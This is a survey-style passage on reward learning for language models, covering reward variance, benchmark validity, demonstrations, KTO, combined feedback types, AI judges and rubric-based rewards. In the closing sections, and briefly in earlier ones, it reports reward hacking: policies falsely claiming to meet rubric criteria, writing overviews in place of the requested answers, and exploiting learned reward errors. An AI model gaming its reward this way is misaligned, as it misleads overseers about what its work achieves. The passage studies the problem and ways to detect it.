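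To test the theory, the researchers trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on several rewards. They used ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, as a substitute for true human preferences. The training pairs for the learned rewards came from the policy's own responses, from the public dataset UltraFeedback, or from a mix. The researchers also compressed the true reward, keeping every ranking but shrinking the gaps between scores, and then put all the rewards on a common scale.

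| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly with the compressed reward than with less accurate learned rewards. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one learned reward even beat the true reward. It lost that lead with longer training, as the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse as the policy exploited their errors.

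After one epoch, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because the test included only a handful of rewards, one of which was built to be perfectly accurate but slow to train with. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own reward the most, but the true reward didn't rise as much because the model was inaccurate.

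Slow learning is an optimisation problem, and neither the binary format nor coverage is its main cause. Binary labels can't guarantee a useful spread of rewards, but even labels that measured every gap between responses exactly would only give the developer the true reward, and the model learned more slowly from that at first.

### When a correct reward is unhelpful

Precise labels can even slow training down. Suppose a policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. By the same formula, the mediocre answer's logit starts growing about 26 times as fast as the best answer's, because the mediocre answer is much more common. The policy comes to give mostly mediocre answers, and the best one becomes even rarer.

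Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. Wrongly giving the mediocre answer a reward of −1 avoids the delay, so in this case an error in the reward is useful.

They found a similar effect in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to follow two formatting instructions at once. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model with partial credit sometimes learned only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. A program checked whether the model followed the instructions, so the result doesn't concern human labels directly, but it is a reason not to assume that a finer-grained reward always trains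 a better policy.

### Do benchmarks predict policy quality?

*RewardBench* (2024) made pairwise accuracy the standard test for language reward models. By October, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had reported that, among the top models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained on those models.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. In most of it, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The Ties section tests the sizes of rewards as well as their order. It uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

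The team then checked the benchmark against both main uses of a reward model. For best-of-N, 113 reward models each picked one of 16 responses to each question in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the picks was high, at 0.87, but the reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among a few strong models.

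Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy with each of 17 reward models. Benchmark scores helped somewhat to identify the weakest reward models. But models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies if they were built from the same language model as the policy and trained on similar kinds of prompts. Reward models that didn't meet both conditions did much worse. Some of the highest scorers gave little or no improvement. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

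This difference between best-of-N and reinforcement learning fits the theory. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and it moves the policy towards responses that the benchmark may not contain.

Later results are no more encouraging. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. Their adjusted accuracy measure ignored misordered pairs if the rejected response still scored below the policy's average, since training wouldn't promote that response. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write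 didn't consistently help.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily give better results on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts. A 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to push the policy towards longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept answer length much more stable. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), by contrast, reports that its own test, which covers personal preferences, predicts policy quality much better than other benchmarks.

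*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case for richer labels. It studied generative reward models, which write out an analysis before naming the better response. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following.

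The two models differed in how often they gave sound reasons for their correct choices. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct choice and check the reward models' explanations against it. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 37% of its correct choices and Qwen3-14B for 20%. For example, a model might correctly choose a comforting reply, but because it uses bullet points. A policy can exploit that by adding bullet points.

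The binary format contributes directly to this failure because a label that records only the winner rewards bad reasons as much as good ones. When the team trained Qwen3-14B further on labels alone, its accuracy on another benchmark, HelpSteer3, rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct choices with unsound reasons also rose, from 40% to 47%. Training that required both the right choice and a matching reason raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29%. The resulting policy averaged 61.7 across eight tests, compared with 59.4 for the policy from label-only training.

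Across the reward models in the study, ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.38 with policy quality. Counting a choice as correct only if the reason also matched a reference reason raised the correlation to 0.92. This may overstate the benefit, because there were only a few reward models and the team had trained several of them to give matching reasons. The reference reasons also came mostly from an AI model that knew the right answer, so they may differ from the reasons of the people who made the choices.

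## What do other kinds of feedback add to comparisons?

A person who can say which of two answers is better can often also write a third answer, reject both, or list what a good answer needs. Collecting only comparisons leaves out this information but simplifies both data collection and the model.

### The case for comparisons alone

With a single format, a developer writes one set of instructions, builds one interface and fits all the data with one formula. The developer doesn't have to decide how much weight to give a demonstration relative to a comparison. Judges don't have to be able to do the task themselves.

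Experiments are also easier to interpret when they use only comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot learned a backflip from comparisons alone, so comparisons can carry enough information to teach one. If the robot had also copied an expert, we couldn't tell which kind of feedback had taught it the backflip. This matters to researchers, but a company that wants the best possible chatbot has no reason to leave out useful data.

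The main practical objection to comparisons is that they provide information slowly. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits per person per hour. This seems about right, since a judge who takes 3 to 5 seconds per answer gives 720 to 1,200 answers an hour, and each carries at most one bit. Judges can also compare only behaviour that the policy already produces. If an agent never leaves the first room of a game, no clip shows the other rooms.

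### Demonstrations in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues, from DeepMind and OpenAI, used demonstrations to address both problems in nine Atari games. An expert first played some episodes, and the policy learned to imitate them. An annotator then compared 1.7-second clips of the policy's play, as in the 2017 method, and the policy trained on the fitted reward, with a penalty for departing from the expert's moves. In some runs, the software also labelled some pairs automatically, matching clips from the early policy with clips of the expert and recording the expert's as preferred.

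Demonstrations helped most in games where a beginner rarely finds a reward by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned only from comparisons made no progress. In Qbert, 1,100 comparisons plus demonstrations beat 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly in the games that benefited. Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. However, they plotted performance against the number of labels, which leaves out the time spent recording demonstrations.

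Adding comparisons to demonstrations also improved on pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The combined method outperformed human players on Pong and Enduro, which even perfect imitation couldn't have done.

Demonstrations show the agent situations it wouldn't have found by itself, but the demonstrator's weaknesses introduce a new source of error. In Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly, demonstrations made the agent worse. In Breakout, the expert never used the strong strategy of tunnelling behind the wall, so the automatic labels, which always favoured the expert, hurt performance.

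Most of these results come from a program that labelled clips by the game's score. Labels from human annotators worked about as well in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Annotators tended to prefer clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Demonstrations showed the agent where to go more reliably.

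### One demonstration, then questions

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, measured how many comparisons a demonstration can replace. Their reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and the software keeps a probability for every possible set of weights w. A demonstration updates these probabilities:

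new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × exp[β × (reward of the demonstration under w)]

Weights that give the demonstration a high reward become more likely. The constant β sets how much to trust the demonstrator. The software then picks the comparisons expected to provide the most information about the weights, and stops when another answer isn't worth the person's time.

With simulated users, one demonstration plus 10 comparisons gave estimates as accurate as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing game and 20 with a robot arm. So one demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons.

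On the robot arm, starting with three demonstrations worked worse than starting with one, but better than starting with none. Good demonstrations are hard to produce on that task, and each poor one shifts probability further from the true weights.

Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They significantly preferred the robot trained on both kinds of feedback. Many participants had struggled to steer the arm, and some robots trained only on demonstrations had learned to avoid an obstacle so strongly that they didn't reach for the goal. The study shows what comparisons add to demonstrations but not the reverse, because no group gave only comparisons. Participants didn't find the combined method easier, partly because the software took about 45 seconds to produce each comparison.

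Even a skilled demonstration can show the wrong behavior. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. If so, a car that copied their driving perfectly would still not drive the way they want, and comparisons could correct this.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Chatbot users often click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a single response. The Bradley-Terry loss can't use these labels because it needs a comparison between two responses. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that needs only a prompt, a response and a label of "desirable" or "undesirable". Like direct preference optimization (DPO), the method trains the policy without a separate reward model.

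The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The method first measures how much more likely a response has become since the start of training:

r = log [probability under the policy / probability under the starting model]

It compares r with a reference point z, which is roughly the average of r over the policy's own responses. With the default weights, the loss is

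1 − σ(β × (r − z)) for a desirable response

1 − σ(β × (z − r)) for an undesirable one

where σ is the logistic function. Training therefore pushes desirable responses above the reference point and undesirable ones below it.

A label that contradicts the model affects KTO very differently from a Bradley-Terry fit. In the table, distance is the reward gap for Bradley-Terry and β × (r − z) for KTO, and pull is how strongly the label changes the model.

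| Distance on the wrong side | Bradley-Terry loss | Bradley-Terry pull | KTO loss | KTO pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

A misclick on an obvious case has a large effect on a Bradley-Terry fit but almost none under KTO. However, KTO treats correct labels that are hard to learn the same way as misclicks, so it may ignore both. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to work better than KTO when preferences are consistent and have little noise.

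In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a test of school mathematics, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. It still scored 50.0% when KTO used only one response from each pair, half the data. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still beat DPO after the team discarded 90% of the desirable responses and increased the weight of the rest.

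Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can in principle supply the absolute judgement that pairs lack, since a user can reject both of two dangerous answers. These experiments didn't test that, because Ethayarajh and colleagues split existing preference pairs and labelled every winner desirable and every loser undesirable, an assumption they describe as naive. In the earlier example of two dangerous doses for a toddler, the slightly less wrong dose would be labelled desirable.

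Single labels also depend on how strict or generous each judge is, a difference that cancels out in a comparison, and they don't show which of two acceptable answers is better. But real thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels cost much less to collect than pairs, and researchers continue to use the method. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

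*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six feedback formats in ten simulated control and driving tasks. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward and from expert policies.

| Feedback | What the program supplied | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip | Squared error |
| Comparison | The better of two clips | Bradley-Terry |
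| Demonstration | An expert clip, treated as better than random behaviour | Bradley-Terry |
| Correction | An expert's improved version of a clip, treated as better than the original | Bradley-Terry |
| Description | The average reward of a group of similar situations and actions | Squared error |
| Description preference | The better of two such groups | Bradley-Terry |

Other formats matched or beat comparisons in every environment. The two kinds of description generally did best, though demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. The descriptions also held up better with added errors.

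This is evidence against assuming that comparisons are always the best format, but it is little help in deciding what to ask people for. Each dataset had 10,000 items, regardless of how much effort a person would need to produce each one. A description gave the reward model the average true reward of a group of situations, which no human judge could state. Real people also make different kinds of mistakes in different formats, whereas most of the program's errors came from the same simple noise.

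Metz and colleagues then trained policies on the average of all six reward models. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, this matched the best single format. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, it did no better than the average single format, and sometimes worse. Giving less weight to reward models that seemed uncertain didn't solve the problem, possibly because the uncertainty estimates were poor.

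### Putting different types on one scale

Averaging rewards learned from different kinds of feedback is difficult because they come in different units, and the choice of unit can change the result. Suppose a model trained on ratings gives clip A a 3 and clip B an 8, while a model trained on comparisons gives A a 1 and B a −1. B's average is 1.5 higher. But comparisons don't fix an absolute unit, so a developer could just as well multiply the second model's scores by 3, which would make A's average 0.5 higher.

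Kaufmann and colleagues describe three ways to combine feedback formats. The first is to convert everything to one format, for example by turning demonstrations into comparisons. The second is to assume that one hidden reward explains all the feedback, as in the choice-set account. The third is to use each format for a different purpose, such as one to define the goal and another to set safety limits.

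*MAVRL* (2026) takes the second approach. It fits one reward to all the data, using a separate probability formula for each kind of feedback, so the developer no longer has to balance separate losses by hand. It reports better rewards and more robust policies than any single type of feedback produces.

Combining kinds of feedback still requires deciding how much weight to give each, because each formula makes an assumption about how noisy its feedback is. In their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues set β to 0.02 for demonstrations, so a unit of reward counted fifty times less in a demonstration than in a comparison. A much higher β would have let one clumsy demonstration outweigh many clear answers. If two kinds of feedback conflict because people want one thing and do another, no setting of β can show which to believe.

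### Who supplies the comparisons now?

Language model developers increasingly replace or supplement human judges with AI judges, which are language models prompted to compare or score responses. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, an AI judge rated responses from 1 to 5, and the developers paired the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Lambert reports that many new projects use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of human data.

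Cost is one reason to use an AI judge instead of human labelers. Lambert describes a human data contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one, with data arriving in weekly batches over about six weeks. Speed also matters, because comparisons work best on responses from the model in training or a closely related one. An AI judge can label those responses as soon as the model generates them, while a late batch of human labels may cover responses from a model the developer has already replaced.

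Companies still collect human comparisons. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models. Some companies also collect comparisons from their users. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses and asks which is better, though companies may use such answers only for evaluation. The image generator Midjourney shows several images and trains on which one the user selects. The balance between human and AI comparisons used for the latest language models isn't public.

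AI judges provide more labels, but no new information about what people want. They also tend to repeat the same mistakes, so if a judge prefers long answers, collecting more of its labels won't average out that bias.

For mathematics and code, a program can often replace the judge by comparing an answer with the known solution or running tests. Developers can use the result directly as a reward, or pair a correct response with an incorrect one to make a preference pair. Unlike a comparison, the program's check shows whether a response is correct, but only in the respects it tests, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning can still get full marks.

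People can also explain their judgement in writing. A critique supplies the reason that a choice leaves out, but it requires more work from the annotator and a more complicated training method. The results so far are mixed. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the reward model that learned to write explanations scored lower than the one that learned only the choice, while *R-Align* got better policies by training on reasons.

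### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. It extends automatic checking to questions without a single right answer, such as medical advice. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. A second language model judges each response against the list, and the score is

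score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

A mathematics problem with a known answer is a special case in which there is only one criterion. The table applies the team's weights to two invented answers about giving medicine to a toddler.

| Criterion | Type and weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the child's weight | Essential, 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
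| States the maximum daily dose | Important, 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | Optional, 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids recommending an adult dose | Pitfall, 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Unlike a single choice, the rubric shows why A scored higher. It also gives each answer an absolute score, so a developer can see that both fall short. But B is only 0.07 behind even though it recommends a dangerous dose. If A had also used technical language, it would have scored 0.66 and lost. The developer set the weights, and nothing in the data shows whether they match what people care about. Scores for different prompts all range from 0 to 1, but an easy rubric will still produce higher scores than a hard one.

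Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score from 1 to 10, which worked better than adding up weights. On a set of 1,000 medical conversations from the benchmark HealthBench, a policy trained this way scored 35.9%. A policy trained on the judge's overall scores without a rubric scored 23.9%, or 31.7% if the judge could see a reference answer. When the language model wrote the rubrics without a reference answer, the policy scored 32.0%, so the knowledge in the references accounted for much of the benefit.

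HealthBench grades responses with rubrics, which favours policies trained on rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues also didn't compare their method with a reward model trained on preferences.

### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes that comparison. Its researchers collected 130,000 user instructions and had a large language model write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each one, based on ways sample responses could fail. The same model then scored responses from 0 to 100 on each item, and small programs helped with items such as counting commas.

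The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote two responses to each prompt. The researchers labelled the response with the higher weighted score as the winner, kept the 40% of pairs with the largest differences, and trained the policy on them with DPO. Each of the other methods used a different judge to pick the winner. Two judges, Skywork and ArmoRM, are existing reward models trained on preference data. The others prompted the same large language model without a checklist, either to give one overall score or to rate four general qualities.

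| Source of the labels | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| AI judge, four qualities | 69.1 | 71.5 | 80.0 |
| AI judge, overall score | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 |

IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as starting every sentence with the same letter, and its loose version allows small formatting differences. InFoBench tests more open-ended requirements. The checklist was the only source of labels that improved the policy on all five benchmarks in the study. But on AlpacaEval, which covers general requests, Skywork beat the checklist by a large margin.

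The results support a narrower claim than the one in the title. Checklists work well for instructions with many separate requirements, which three of the five benchmarks measure. The reward models were also smaller than the AI judge and had learned from other people's preferences about other responses, so the experiment didn't compare two ways to label the same data with the same effort. The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, where the same judge gave much more useful labels with a checklist than without one. Even this gap may be partly due to the checking programs and how the researchers selected pairs.

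The checklist scores also became binary choices before they reached the policy. The method replaced the human judge and kept the pairwise format.

### When a policy learns to please the rubric

In early runs of the checklist study, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers fixed this by requiring in every checklist that the response directly address the request.

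A newer problem is harder to fix by adding one more criterion. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy whose responses increasingly claimed to meet the rubric even when they lacked the requested derivation or explanation. At one point in training, all eight responses got full marks on 41.2% of prompts. On those prompts, the rubric scores could not rank the responses, though a judge comparing them might still have found a difference.

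*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this problem by grading each response twice, once with the judge used in training and once with a stronger model from a different family. If the training judge marks more and more criteria as met that the stronger model marks as unmet, the policy is probably learning to raise its score without improving its responses. The stronger model can be wrong too, so agreement between the two doesn't prove that a response is good.

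*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rubrics can also go out of date. A list of an early policy's common mistakes may miss those of a later policy. Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar problem in Atari, where agents persistently exploited learned rewards only when the researchers stopped collecting new comparisons.

Using several kinds of feedback may limit the damage. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used automatic checks for questions with known answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and found that the combination did better than either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

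Some rubric methods still depend on comparisons. The judge in *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares two responses at a time, using criteria adapted to them, instead of scoring each separately. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both when the resulting judgment matches the recorded preference in a dataset of pairs. If the people who labelled those pairs favoured long answers, a rubric that gives credit for more detail will predict their choices well, and training will reward it.
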